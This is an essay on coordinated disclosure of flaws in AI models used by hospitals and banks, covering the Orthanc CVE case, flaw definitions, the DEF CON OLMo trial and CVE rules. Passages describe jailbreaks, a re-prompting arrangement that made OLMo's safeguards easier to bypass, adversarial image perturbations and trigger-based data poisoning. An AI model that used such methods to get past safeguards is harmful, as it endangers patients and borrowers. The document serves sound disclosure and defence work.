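# Coordinated disclosure of model flaws in AI systems used in healthcare, finance and similar sectors

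## How software flaws are disclosed, and what an AI system in a hospital or bank consists of

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the practice of reporting a weakness in a product privately to the people who can fix it, then publishing it once they have a fix or an agreed deadline has passed. A vulnerability here is a weakness that someone can exploit to break a security property, such as the confidentiality or integrity of data or the availability of the system. Software companies and independent researchers developed the practice for code. Hospitals and banks now also run trained AI models that score patients and borrowers or answer their questions, and those models have faults of their own. How well CVD works for these faults depends on its assumptions, which are easiest to see in a case where it worked more or less as intended.

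### One flaw, from discovery to installation

Orthanc is an open-source server on which hospitals store and process medical images. CERT/CC's *Multiple Heap Buffer Overflows in Orthanc DICOM Server* (2026) lists nine vulnerabilities in it, found by Simon Weber and Volker Schönefeld of the security firm Machine Spirits. One of them, CVE-2026-5442, is in the code that decodes images. The server calculates how much memory an image needs by multiplying its dimensions. Orthanc accepted files that declared dimensions so large that the product exceeded the largest number the server could store for it and wrapped round to a small one. The server could then read or write outside the memory it had reserved. An attacker could use such a file to crash the server and might, under certain conditions, run code on it.

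The finders reported the flaws to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a unit of Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between finders and vendors. CERT/CC notified Orthanc's developers on 12 March 2026. On 24 March the developers confirmed all nine flaws and said a patch was ready for version 1.12.11. Everyone involved kept the flaws secret for four weeks. This agreed silence, called an embargo, gives the vendor time to write and test a fix before attackers learn of the weakness. For another hospital imaging product, the timeline in Zero Day Initiative's *MedDream PACS Server DICOM File Parsing Stack-based Buffer Overflow* (2025) runs for four months, from 10 December 2024 to 9 April 2025.

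On 2 April CERT/CC reserved an identifier for the flaw under the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, according to the copy of the record in GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database. A CVE identifier is a unique public number for one vulnerability, which can be used in a hospital's scanning software, a vendor's release notes and a government warning to refer to the same flaw. CERT/CC published the record on 9 April, along with an advisory in which it listed the affected versions and urged users to upgrade.

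CERT/CC wrote in that advisory that Orthanc had already released version 1.12.11, but the project's citation file, edited by its developer Jodogne (2026), dates the release to 14 April. If the file is right, the flaws were public for five days before most users could install the fixed version. The finders withheld their full technical account for longer. Schönefeld and Weber (2026), in *Heap Buffer Overflow in DICOM Image Decoder (Palette Color Decode)*, date the full disclosure of a related flaw to 28 April.

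By 14 April the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had added a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 to the record. The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a formula that combines several ratings. In this case, an attacker could reach the server over a network without an account or help from a user, and could seriously damage confidentiality, integrity and availability. CVSS measures how bad a successful attack would be in technical terms, but not how likely one is or what would happen to patients. The record also gives a separate statistical estimate of the chance of exploitation, about one in 6,000. Even the damage ratings involve some guesswork. Schönefeld and Weber also gave the sibling flaw a 9.8, but noted that they had not demonstrated the code execution on which its confidentiality and integrity ratings rest.

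Publishing a flaw does not fix the servers that have it. The volunteers who maintain the Debian operating system still list the Orthanc packages in two of its releases as vulnerable, and they class the flaw as minor (Debian, *CVE-2026-5442*). A hospital that relies on those packages has to notice this and act. Installing an update may not be enough, because a server can keep running an old process after an administrator installs the patched package, as Syed and Khan (2026) point out in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure*.

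### Who does what

The finder discovers the flaw and decides whether to report it. The vendor supplies the product and, by custom, fixes it. A coordinator carries messages between them, which helps most when several vendors share the same faulty component. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is authorised to assign CVE identifiers within a stated scope, and is often a company numbering the flaws in its own products. The deployer (here, the hospital) uses the product and has to install the fix. CERT/CC's advisory lists only Orthanc as notified, so hospitals presumably learned of the flaws when everyone else did.

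Coordinating a disclosure and assigning a CVE identifier are separate jobs, although CERT/CC did both in the Orthanc case. MITRE, a non-profit organisation and CNA of last resort, assigns identifiers when no more specific CNA will do so. It states that a request for an identifier does not make it the coordinator. The finder and the vendor remain responsible for coordination. A finder could therefore obtain a CVE identifier before the vendor has heard about the flaw.

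Syed and Khan therefore treat four events as separate: notifying the vendor, releasing a public advisory, reserving a CVE identifier and publishing the CVE record. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, cover deciding whether something is a vulnerability, assigning the identifier and notifying others in separate chapters. With ordinary software, the events usually follow one another closely enough that the distinction doesn't matter, but someone who finds a flaw in a model may complete one step and never reach the next.

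Vendors also vary in how prepared they are to handle flaw reports from outsiders. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) describes companies with long engineering experience in their own field that are strong in safety engineering or regulatory compliance but weak in internet security. Makers of medical equipment may well fit this description. The guide also notes that operators of online services can often fix the product for most customers quickly, while fixing an embedded device may require new firmware or a physical replacement.

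### From full disclosure to the guidance of 2026

CERT/CC has coordinated reports of software flaws since it was founded in 1988. During the 1990s many researchers came to distrust private reporting, because vendors could leave a report unaddressed for as long as they liked. On Bugtraq, a mailing list that began in 1993, researchers often published complete details at once. Supporters of this "full disclosure" argued that users had a right to protect themselves and that only public embarrassment made vendors act. Vendors answered that it helped attackers before anyone had a patch, and in 2001 Scott Culp of Microsoft complained of "information anarchy". The compromise that emerged was for the finder to tell the vendor first but give it limited time. In 2000 CERT/CC adopted a policy of publishing after a set period even if no fix existed. The CVE program had started in 1999 to end the confusion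 caused by one flaw having several names.

Two later standards cover the vendor's role. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a vendor receives reports and publishes advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how it investigates and repairs flaws internally. In an older version of its rules, the CVE Program suggested that CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) follow both where possible. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Policy Resources* lists policy guides, including a US government template written with safety-critical sectors in mind. In its 2017 guide, which collects practical experience, CERT/CC describes coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) as a process in which someone who has found a vulnerability keeps asking what to do with the information and whom else to tell, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one".

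The latest official guidance is CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), issued on 15 July with the US National Security Agency and partner bodies from Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise vendors to publish a policy that tells researchers what they may test, to promise not to sue those who follow it, and to answer reports within a set time, such as two to three business days. They also warn against non-disclosure agreements and against silent fixes, where a vendor repairs a flaw without telling customers about it. The guidance addresses software manufacturers and online service providers, and has no separate provisions for trained models.

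Poireault (2026), in *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*, reported that on 17 September CISA moved from CERT/CC's case-handling platform to one it manages itself, and that it now calls vendors "suppliers" and finders "reporters". The US government has also promoted Gold Eagle, an AI-powered clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. Experts quoted in Geller's (2026) *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought the government's promises were overblown, but acknowledged that the program could help organisations decide what to patch first.

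### The layers of a deployed AI system

The examples here are a scoring model and an assistant built on a language model. In a hospital, the scoring model uses a patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results to estimate the probability of, for example, serious deterioration within a day. At a lender, it uses income, debts and payment history to estimate the probability of default. The assistant answers patients' messages about appointments, medicines and symptoms.

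The assistant's lowest layer is a base model, a general-purpose language model that a developer has trained on a very large body of text and offers to customers in many industries. A health-software company may then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as clinical conversations. Each time the model is used, it also receives standing instructions, such as to send anyone with chest pain to the emergency services, and documents that the software retrieves to suit the question, such as a hospital leaflet or part of the patient's record. Ordinary application code surrounds these layers and handles logins, fetches records and filters messages. The last layer is the human workflow, in which a nurse may check every draft before it goes out, one in twenty, or none.

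A scoring model has a simpler stack. The vendor often trains it directly on past records, so there is no base model. Instead of fine-tuning the model, a hospital may recalibrate it on its own patients. The model has no written instructions, but somebody has to choose the threshold above which a score sets off an alarm or stops a loan. The application code has to deliver the right laboratory value in the right unit, and a nurse or loan officer has to decide what to do with the score.

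If the assistant tells a patient to take the wrong dose, the base model may have learned something false, or the fine-tuning examples may have contained an error. The leaflet may be out of date, the code may have fetched another patient's record, or the nurse may have approved the draft without reading it. The patient and an outside finder see the same message in every case, but a different organisation may have to fix each cause. Existing practice suits faults in the application code, which are the same kind of problem as the Orthanc flaw. Model flaws, which come from what the model has learned, are harder to handle.

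### Weights, and why there is no faulty line

What a model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The simplest scoring models have few enough of them to write down. A logistic regression computes

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here the x's are facts about the patient, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and the second line turns the sum z into a probability p between 0 and 1. A positive weight raises the predicted risk and a negative one lowers it. A computer, not a programmer, sets the weights and b during training. It compares the model's predictions with what happened to past patients, adjusts the values slightly to shrink the error, and repeats this until the error stops falling.

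*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes models trained on the records of pneumonia patients that learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care and the extra treatment kept more of them alive. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the care that had lowered their risk.

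In Orthanc, Schönefeld and Weber could name the source file and line of the faulty check, and the fix was to do the arithmetic with larger numbers and reject dimensions beyond what the imaging standard permits. In the pneumonia case, by contrast, a programmer could read every line of code and find nothing wrong. The program adds and multiplies correctly, and the weight for asthma accurately reflects the records. The problem is a mismatch between those records and how a hospital would use the score.

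An expert can look up the weight that a logistic regression gives to asthma and notice a problem. A large language model has billions of weights, and many of them contribute to each word of each answer. The program that runs the model is fairly short and stays the same when a developer swaps in new weights, so reading it reveals almost nothing about the medical advice the model will give. Researchers have traced some behaviours to particular internal structures, but this is still far less precise than identifying a faulty line of code. Most such systems also pick each word partly at random from a list of likely candidates, so the assistant may answer a question properly nine times and badly the tenth. A vendor who tries the finder's example only once may therefore see no problem.

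### Four assumptions behind the practice

CVD assumes that people can recognise a flaw. In Orthanc's case this was easy, because a server clearly should not write outside its own memory. CISA and its partners define a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in software, hardware or configuration, which settles most cases involving code. A risk score that is somewhat less accurate for patients over eighty is harder to judge, because someone first has to decide how much inaccuracy is too much.

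It also assumes there is a vendor. The same guidance uses the CVE Program's definition of a supplier, an entity "typically responsible for and capable of investigating vulnerability reports" and developing fixes. But when CERT/CC published a note on a weakness shared by all classifiers trained with gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights, its staff could not say whom to notify. The inventors of the method had deployed nothing, and there was no easy way to tell which products used it.

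Then there has to be a fix, such as a version 1.12.11 that removes the fault and changes nothing else in the product. Without a fix, the only advice left is to stop using the product. CERT/CC caused controversy in 2004 merely by suggesting that people use a different browser, and its staff now ask readers to imagine similar advice to use a different bank.

The last assumption, that secrecy protects users while the vendor works on a fix, holds only up to a point even for ordinary software. CISA and its partners caution that attackers may find the same flaw independently during a long embargo, and that leaks become more likely as more parties join. Syed and Khan note that in the October 2026 case of two flaws in the web language PHP, Amazon's cloud division reported attempts to exploit them that predated public disclosure. A model flaw may cause harm without an attacker. If a risk score is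 too low for one group of patients, it stays too low throughout the embargo, and the nurse who could have allowed for the error does not know about it.

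## What counts as a flaw in a model

People who work on AI systems do not agree on what counts as a flaw, so it is unclear whether a hospital should report, for example, that its risk score is less accurate for patients over eighty. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) notes that the field has no widely accepted standard for categorising weaknesses. Its own definition covers any weakness that someone could exploit to produce undesired effects, including incorrect predictions. Every model makes some incorrect predictions, so a definition this broad does little to separate defects from ordinary imperfection.

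### Vulnerability, flaw, hazard and incident

CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy. The cause can be a programming error, a design decision, a configuration or a change in the system's surroundings. A weakness can meet this definition even if nobody knows how to fix it or the vendor never wrote down the rule it breaks. The CVE Program uses a narrower definition that requires damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability.

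*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw in almost the same words but widens the policy to cover safety and other undesirable effects as well as security. Under this definition, a flaw need not involve an attacker or have hurt anyone yet. The paper defines a hazard and a vulnerability identically, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and notes only that safety engineers prefer the first term and security professionals the second. It is more useful to reserve "vulnerability" for a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

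The usual definition of an AI incident comes from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines it as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to health (including mental health), critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm, and near misses count as hazards. CERT/CC uses "incident" more loosely, for any violation or attempted violation of a security policy. A failed attempt to break into a hospital's systems is therefore an incident under CERT/CC's definition but at most a hazard under the OECD's.

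The score that runs too low for patients over eighty has a flaw if the vendor said or implied that it works for all adults. A ward that relies on the score to decide which patients need hourly checks creates a hazard. When a patient with a low score deteriorates, the ward has had a near miss if a nurse happens to look in, and an incident if nobody does and the patient suffers for it. There is a vulnerability only if someone could exploit the score on purpose, for example by changing a laboratory value that the software accepts without checking.

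A hazard can also exist without a flaw. A hospital that runs a score designed for adults on children creates a hazard even if the score itself is sound. Perset and Aranda count harm from uses outside a system's intended purpose as an AI incident, so a resulting injury to a child would qualify.

The labels matter because reporting channels use them to decide which reports to accept. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that Anthropic's and Google's forms accepted vulnerabilities, CISA's accepted security incidents and the AI Incident Database accepted almost anything. Their tool, FLARE-AI, accepts every kind of flaw and sorts reports by whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it.

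### A flaw as a departure from the declared purpose

An implicit policy is hard to enforce because the vendor can always deny that it existed. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) instead tie the definition of a flaw to a document. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". The intent is the model's stated purpose, including its intended users and expected performance. The scope sets out which inputs and uses the vendor considers valid and which limitations it already knows about. They modelled Coordinated Flaw Disclosure (CFD) on CVD, but each system has its own standard rather than sharing a universal definition of a vulnerability.

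The vendor sets that standard in an extended model card. Many developers already publish model cards, which describe a model's uses and test results, but if a card is vague, a finder cannot show that the model falls short of it. Cattell and colleagues ask for a mission statement and as many precise measures as possible. In one example, the vendor of a malware detector commits to a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a false-negative rate of 10% on each customer's own data, provided the customer has more than 100 machines. A hospital could check a similar commitment against its own records. The vendor also lists, under scope, known problems that it does not intend to fix or cannot fix in the next year.

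A finder then submits sample inputs, the outputs the system should not have produced, and an argument that these outputs violate the card. The vendor checks whether the samples support the argument, then decides whether the behaviour falls within the scope and contradicts the intent. It may reject the report because the behaviour is out of scope or because the samples are biased or incomplete.

The finder can appeal any rejection to an independent panel of adjudicators, who may examine confidential data that the vendor will not show the finder. Cattell and colleagues want this panel because either side can mislead the public, the finder by collecting damning but untypical errors and the vendor by dismissing a real problem with statistics that nobody else can see. After accepting a report, the vendor keeps the samples and tests later versions against them, since retraining can bring an old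 problem back.

McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024), in *To Err is AI*, describe a two-day trial of the idea at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, where 495 participants filed 200 reports against OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and won $7,400 in prizes. The trial was a weak test of the adjudication. Cattell and colleagues had planned for independent experts to settle disputes, but the people who ruled on the reports came from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, its partner in OLMo's safety program. Volunteers helped participants make their case.

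The trial showed why a card has to describe a whole system. A second model, WildGuard, screened OLMo's conversations for harmful content. When it detected some, the software prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of blocking the answer. This more permissive arrangement, which participants could not see, made the safeguards easier to bypass. Many of their reports therefore reflected how the two models were connected. In the terms used here, these were flaws but not necessarily model flaws.

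### Why one wrong output proves little

The DEF CON panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review. The most common reason was that a participant had shown one example of a known kind of failure without showing that it was systematic. In software security, a single file that crashes a server is enough to prove a flaw, but users expect a model to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues use the example of a spam filter. A report that it missed one message is of little use to the vendor, while an easy and repeatable way of getting past it is worth reporting.

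Suppose a vendor claims that its model detects pneumonia on chest X-rays with 80% sensitivity, meaning that it catches 80% of patients who have the disease. This claim implies that the model will miss one in five of these patients, so a doctor's report of one missed patient does not contradict it.

An auditor then checks 200 patients who had pneumonia and finds that the model caught 150 of them, or 75%. This is lower than 80%, but another 200 patients would have given a slightly different figure. The usual approximation for a 95% interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result, is

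p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the observed share and n is the number of cases. With p = 0.75 and n = 200, the margin is about 0.06 and the interval runs from about 69% to 81%. The claimed 80% lies inside it, so the audit does not refute the claim. Nor does it confirm it, since a true sensitivity of 70% would fit the result just as well.

If the auditor instead checks 800 patients with pneumonia and the model caught 600, the share is still 75%, but having four times as many cases halves the margin to about 3 percentage points. The interval then runs from about 72% to 78%, and the vendor's claim falls outside it.

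Those 800 patients must all be pneumonia cases. If one patient in twenty has pneumonia, the auditor needs X-rays and confirmed diagnoses for about 16,000 people. A large hospital network may have them, but an outside finder almost certainly does not. This seems to me the best argument for letting adjudicators examine the vendor's data, because otherwise the evidence that could settle the dispute stays with the party that has the least reason to share it.

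A larger sample doesn't help if someone chose the cases because the model got them wrong. At DEF CON, the software logged every prompt and answer, which made it hard for participants to present only the failures. The panel introduced $50 prizes for interesting single examples alongside $500 prizes for systematic failures, and was soon flooded with jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. It stopped paying for single jailbreaks at the end of the first day. This frustrated one security engineer who had relied on them, but after several discussions with the panel he produced systematic demonstrations and left with $2,350.

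Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that some outputs are unacceptable even once. Whether a single output can refute a claim depends on the claim's form. One counterexample refutes "the assistant never recommends more than the maximum dose", but a claim of "80% sensitivity" has to be tested on many patients. A hospital would do well to ask its vendor for a few absolute limits, like the one on dosage, because it can check those without 16,000 X-rays.

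### Escaping through a narrow scope

If a flaw is defined as a departure from the model card, the vendor who writes the card decides what can be a flaw. A company could sell clinics an assistant that answers questions about symptoms and state in the card that the assistant is for general information only. Dangerous medical advice would then be out of scope, however often the assistant gave it.

Something similar happened at DEF CON, apparently in good faith. The organisers had given OLMo a deliberately ambitious model card that claimed support for all common uses of a language model. A participant with a background in policy research showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or made up. The panel then added a disclaimer about legal advice to the card, so the same advice no longer counted as a flaw under the CFD definition. McGregor and colleagues argue that the disclaimer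 makes harm much less likely among responsible users, but that depends on users reading the card, which the trial did not measure.

McGregor and colleagues call this approach denylisting: the vendor permits every use until somebody shows that one is unsafe. Under the alternative, allowlisting, the vendor names the permitted uses and rules out everything else. An allowlist is narrower, but a hospital can check whether its own use is on the list before it buys. They think the best solution is probably a mix of the two.

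Security policies show how readily vendors exclude inconvenient problems. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that only 18% mentioned AI risks. Three of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaking accepted reports of it, and only one of the seven that mentioned hallucination (a model making things up) accepted reports of that. Seven vendors justified exclusions by calling the behaviour expected, eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, and two wrote that they could not patch the problem. These policies govern which reports a company will accept or pay for, not what its product is supposed to do. But the same company would write the model card, and would have similar reasons to keep it short.

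For general-purpose models, Cattell and colleagues propose adding a "common use" clause to the model card, which would bring any widespread use into scope whether or not the vendor intended it. Someone would set a threshold, such as a percentage of users or a number of deployments, and review actual uses every three or six months. If a finder reports a problem with a use outside the stated intent, the adjudicators check whether the use is common, assess the harm and consult the vendor. They may then recommend that the vendor treat the problem as a flaw, or decide that the public should know about it even though it remains out of scope.

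The clause would probably apply to the company with the symptom assistant if thousands of clinics used it in the same way. It would help a single hospital with an unusual use less, because that use might never reach the threshold. Cattell and colleagues leave the threshold blank, and they would initially have each company identify the common uses of its own model, which again gives the vendor some control over what counts as a flaw. The clause also does not cover specialised products, such as a risk score whose vendor declares that it works only at the hospitals where it was tested and then sells it to other hospitals. Cattell wrote in *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, an AI Village note published before the DEF CON trial, that the paper left out drawbacks mostly because nobody had tested the process. The trial used a card with a very broad scope, so it could not show how well the clause handles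 a narrow one.

Two other definitions limit the effect of a narrow model card. Longpre and colleagues count violations of implicit policies as flaws, so a finder could point to the vendor's advertising or to ordinary medical standards. Under the OECD's definition, an injury from an undeclared use is still an incident, so the harm belongs in the incident record even if the card keeps the problem out of the flaw register.

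### A definition that depends on a fix

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calls a reproducible weakness a security vulnerability only if it meets three conditions in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of 27 August 2026. The weakness must be clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable. Malicious actors must be able to exploit it in a way that gives them meaningful help and could reasonably lead to concrete harm in the near term. A specific technical fix must exist and be feasible to implement. These conditions do not depend on the vendor's model card.

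Transluce's disclosure policy, which covers its own conduct, distinguishes security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. Traditional security holes generally count as security vulnerabilities, as do a small minority of weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request. Most other problems with a model's behaviour are behavioural flaws, including flattery, manipulation and harm to users' mental health. The category mainly determines who hears about a flaw first. Transluce will generally warn the developer about a security vulnerability before it tells the public, subject to a time limit, but it decides case by case whether to give any warning about a behavioural flaw.

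Including the fix makes sense because, if no repair is possible, an embargo mostly keeps users ignorant. Transluce makes the related point that public knowledge of behavioural flaws may help consumers choose safer products without helping attackers much.

But people often disagree about whether a fix is feasible. According to Piao and colleagues, Google justified excluding jailbreaks partly by saying that full mitigation may be "completely infeasible". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that Google also considers disclosure programs the wrong tool because the repairs take long-term work across several disciplines. They dispute this, pointing to methods that use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Part of the disagreement may be over what "fix" means. Blocking the known members of a class is much easier than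 guaranteeing that no others exist. Transluce does not specify which standard it means, but it presumably accepts the easier one, since it lists universal jailbreaks among security vulnerabilities.

Counting a weakness as a security vulnerability only if it can be repaired makes the category unstable. A weakness can become a vulnerability when somebody invents a repair, even though it was just as dangerous to users before. The same weakness can also be a vulnerability in one deployment but not in another. A company that runs a model on its own servers can put a new filter in front of it, but it cannot add that filter to copies of the weights that hospitals have already downloaded.

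A more serious problem is that a dangerous weakness with no known fix fails the test, so the developer is no longer presumed to hear about it first. Transluce addresses this with an exception that allows it to withhold details that would mainly benefit malicious actors, especially when nobody can feasibly patch the system. This should prevent the worst outcomes, but it leaves the hardest cases to Transluce's discretion. Advance notice may still be useful when no fix exists, because the developer can warn its customers and a hospital can switch a feature off. CERT/CC's definition avoids this problem because it does not mention repair.

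The incentives at least differ from those in a bug bounty, where a vendor that calls a problem unfixable has a reason to exclude it. If the same vendor persuades Transluce that a problem is unfixable, it weakens its own case for a private warning, because a vendor that wants to hear first has to show that it can act on the information.

### Five cases under both definitions

The table shows how the two definitions would probably classify five problems in hospitals and banks.

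| Case | Coordinated Flaw Disclosure | Transluce's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a scan so that a classifier misreads it | Flaw, unless the vendor has excluded altered images | Security vulnerability if a feasible fix exists |
| A risk score does worse at a new hospital | Flaw if the hospital is within scope and the score misses its stated performance | Behavioural flaw |
| A credit model errs more often for one group | Flaw if the vendor claimed equal accuracy or gave a figure for that group | Behavioural flaw |
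| A user talks a medical chatbot into unsafe advice | Flaw if the card for the whole product rules out such advice | Usually a behavioural flaw |
| Someone has poisoned a model's training data | Flaw once the model's behaviour departs from the card | Security vulnerability if a feasible fix exists |

Small changes to a scan that a radiologist would not notice can make an image classifier give the wrong answer. One of the sample exclusions from Cattell and colleagues covers a standard type of altered image and tells customers not to use the model for sensitive applications. A vendor of diagnostic software could hardly adopt that wording, because diagnosis is a sensitive application. The vendor would lose its market by setting such a narrow scope, which is a better safeguard than the common-use clause. Under Transluce's test, whether this weakness counts as a flaw depends on whether a defence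 such as compressing or blurring the image works well enough to be a fix.

When a risk score is used at a new hospital, its weights stay the same, but the patients, equipment and record-keeping differ. CERT/CC distinguishes a vulnerable product from a vulnerable instance of it because some weaknesses appear only in certain configurations. The same distinction is useful here, since the vendor can truthfully report that the product performs as tested while this hospital's instance fails, as happened with Epic's sepsis model. Under CFD, the hospital has a valid claim only if its patients fall within the declared scope. It also needs enough patients to overcome the sampling problem, and a small hospital may wait years for 800 cases. Recalibration may well fix the score, but Transluce would still call the problem a behavioural flaw because there is no attacker.

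A lender using a credit model can wrongly refuse people who would have repaid or wrongly lend to people who will not. A model may have equal rates of one error across two groups and unequal rates of the other, so the claim that it errs more for one group is imprecise unless the type of error is specified. Cattell and colleagues discuss a model that passes an independent audit after its vendor claims it has no demographic bias, but later turns out to be biased against a group the auditor had not examined. They would count this as a flaw that the affected group needs to know about. If the vendor had claimed only an overall error rate, the same result would not contradict the claim. The law may be stricter. Where it forbids the difference in treatment, a refused loan can be an incident under the OECD's definition, regardless of what the vendor claimed.

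A health company may promise safe answers from a chatbot built on a base model whose developer has declared that the model has no protections. A single unsafe message is then a flaw in the chatbot but not in the base model. Transluce would usually treat it as a behavioural flaw, because a patient who argues the chatbot into approving a double dose is not a malicious actor and gains no power to harm others. Google has similarly said that it excludes jailbreaks from its bounty program because they affect only the user's own session. This makes some sense for an office assistant, but in a clinic the user is the patient the safeguards are supposed to protect.

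An attacker who can add false examples to the training data may be able to make a model misbehave, sometimes only when an input contains a particular trigger. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts such data poisoning among the main attacks on machine learning, and notes that weaknesses from data are often harder to identify precisely. Six of the seven policies that mention data poisoning in Piao and colleagues' sample treat it as in scope, so vendors seem to accept this category more readily than jailbreaks. Transluce would probably count a poisoned model as flawed if the vendor could retrain it on clean data, but its definition also requires the weakness to be reproducible, and a tester who does not know the trigger may be unable to reproduce it. The same difficulty arises under CFD, which defines a flaw by behaviour, because the poisoned model may behave as its model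 card describes in every test. Under CERT/CC's definition, the model is vulnerable from the day a hospital installs it, since the conditions for an attack are already in place.

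## Whether a model flaw can have a CVE identifier

To get a CVE identifier for a flaw in a model, a finder has to persuade a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) that the flaw is a vulnerability and that it meets the tests for assignment. Version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's rules covers both requirements. It gives two definitions of a vulnerability, joined by a semicolon. The program's own definition is narrow and requires harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, while the other, from CERT/CC, is wider. It is unclear from the rules whether a flaw has to satisfy both, but the program advises CNAs to disregard conditions without a security impact, which in practice favours the narrower reading.

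### The current rules, applied to hospitals and banks

A CNA should assign an identifier if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the product is within its scope, and the flaw is public or soon will be. It should also publicly disclose and assign an identifier to any vulnerability that could cause significant harm, or that people other than the CNA and the vendor need to assess or act on. Unlike Transluce's definition, these rules do not require a feasible fix.

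Suppose a hospital runs version 2.3 of a commercial chest X-ray classifier, and a finder shows that a small mark on an image makes it report a diseased lung as healthy. Anyone who can alter images before the classifier processes them can falsify its results, which damages integrity. The hospital's radiologists also need to reassess how far they trust the classifier. Under a literal reading of the rules, this flaw should get a CVE identifier even though the weights cause it.

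The risk score that runs too low for patients over eighty should not get a CVE identifier, because the error occurs without anyone exploiting it. A different rule would exclude a credit model that a bank built for its own use, since CNAs should not assign identifiers to flaws in products that were never publicly available. It is less clear whether a flaw in a fraud detector that the bank bought from a vendor would qualify. Under Rule 4.1.6, which the CVE program reworded in August 2026, CNAs should not count the ability to bypass an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability. The exceptions include a technique that is fundamentally ineffective and a specific vulnerability in its implementation. Every learned detector is imperfect, so a finder would have to argue that one of the exceptions applies. The rule seems to be meant for security products, but its text would not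 stop the X-ray vendor from citing it too.

The vendor could not refuse solely because its product is an AI model. Rule 4.2.3 forbids CNAs from basing a decision solely on the type of technology, and lists artificial intelligence and machine learning among its examples. The CVE Board adopted this principle in April 2024. In a summary of the new rules, the CVE Program (2024) wrote that "nothing is automatically out of bounds", and the notes of a CVE Program workshop that October read "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!" However, a CNA can still decide that a particular model flaw is not a vulnerability, and it still has discretion over what counts as significant harm.

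If the vendor is a CNA, it usually decides first whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it decides that a public flaw is not one, a supervising organisation called a Root has to make its own determination. If the Root disagrees with the vendor, it must direct another CNA to assign an identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. If the flaw is still secret, the finder has to use the program's dispute procedure, which has no set deadline. A finder who expects the vendor to reject a model flaw therefore has some reason to publish first, contrary to what CVD asks.

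### Numbering an algorithm, or every model trained with it

Spring, Galyardt and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, which hosts CERT/CC, considered what would happen if CNAs assigned CVE identifiers to flaws in machine learning. Their thought experiment, in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2020), covers learning algorithms first and then individual trained models.

Their example of a flawed algorithm was gradient descent, on which CERT/CC had published a note, VU#425163, in March 2020. (VU numbers are CERT/CC's own, and this note has no CVE identifier.) The note describes a trained network f with weights θ that gives an input x the label y. An attacker can find a second input x′ such that

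‖x − x′‖ < ε, but f(θ, x) = y and f(θ, x′) = y′

where ε is a small limit on the size of the change and y′ is a different label of the attacker's choosing. In the hospital, x and x′ could be two X-rays that look the same to a radiologist, one of which the classifier labels as pneumonia and the other as healthy. CERT/CC knew of no practical solution. Training on such altered examples makes an attack harder, but does not rule it out.

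Spring and colleagues concluded that the note qualified for a CVE identifier under the rules then in force. CVE-2004-2761, which covers a weakness in the cryptographic algorithm MD5, was a precedent. The first difficulty was how the rules count vulnerabilities. If there is no secure way to use an algorithm, one identifier has to cover every product that uses it, a principle kept in version 4.2.0. Nobody knew a secure way to train a network by gradient descent, so the hospital's X-ray classifier, its dictation software and the bank's fraud detector would all share one identifier, from which their owners could learn nothing specific.

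Scoring the flaw's severity was no easier. The CVSS formula asks for the reasonable worst case, which for an algorithm that can steer a car is a crash. The flaw scored 10.0 out of 10, which Spring and colleagues thought was due more to CVSS than to the flaw. Nobody owns gradient descent, whereas a standards body is responsible for the MD5 specification. Many organisations also require their staff to fix every flaw with a CVE identifier by a deadline, and this flaw had no patch to install. Several of CERT/CC's analysts preferred to treat the problem as a type of weakness and list it in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's catalogue of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. Spring and colleagues left the question open.

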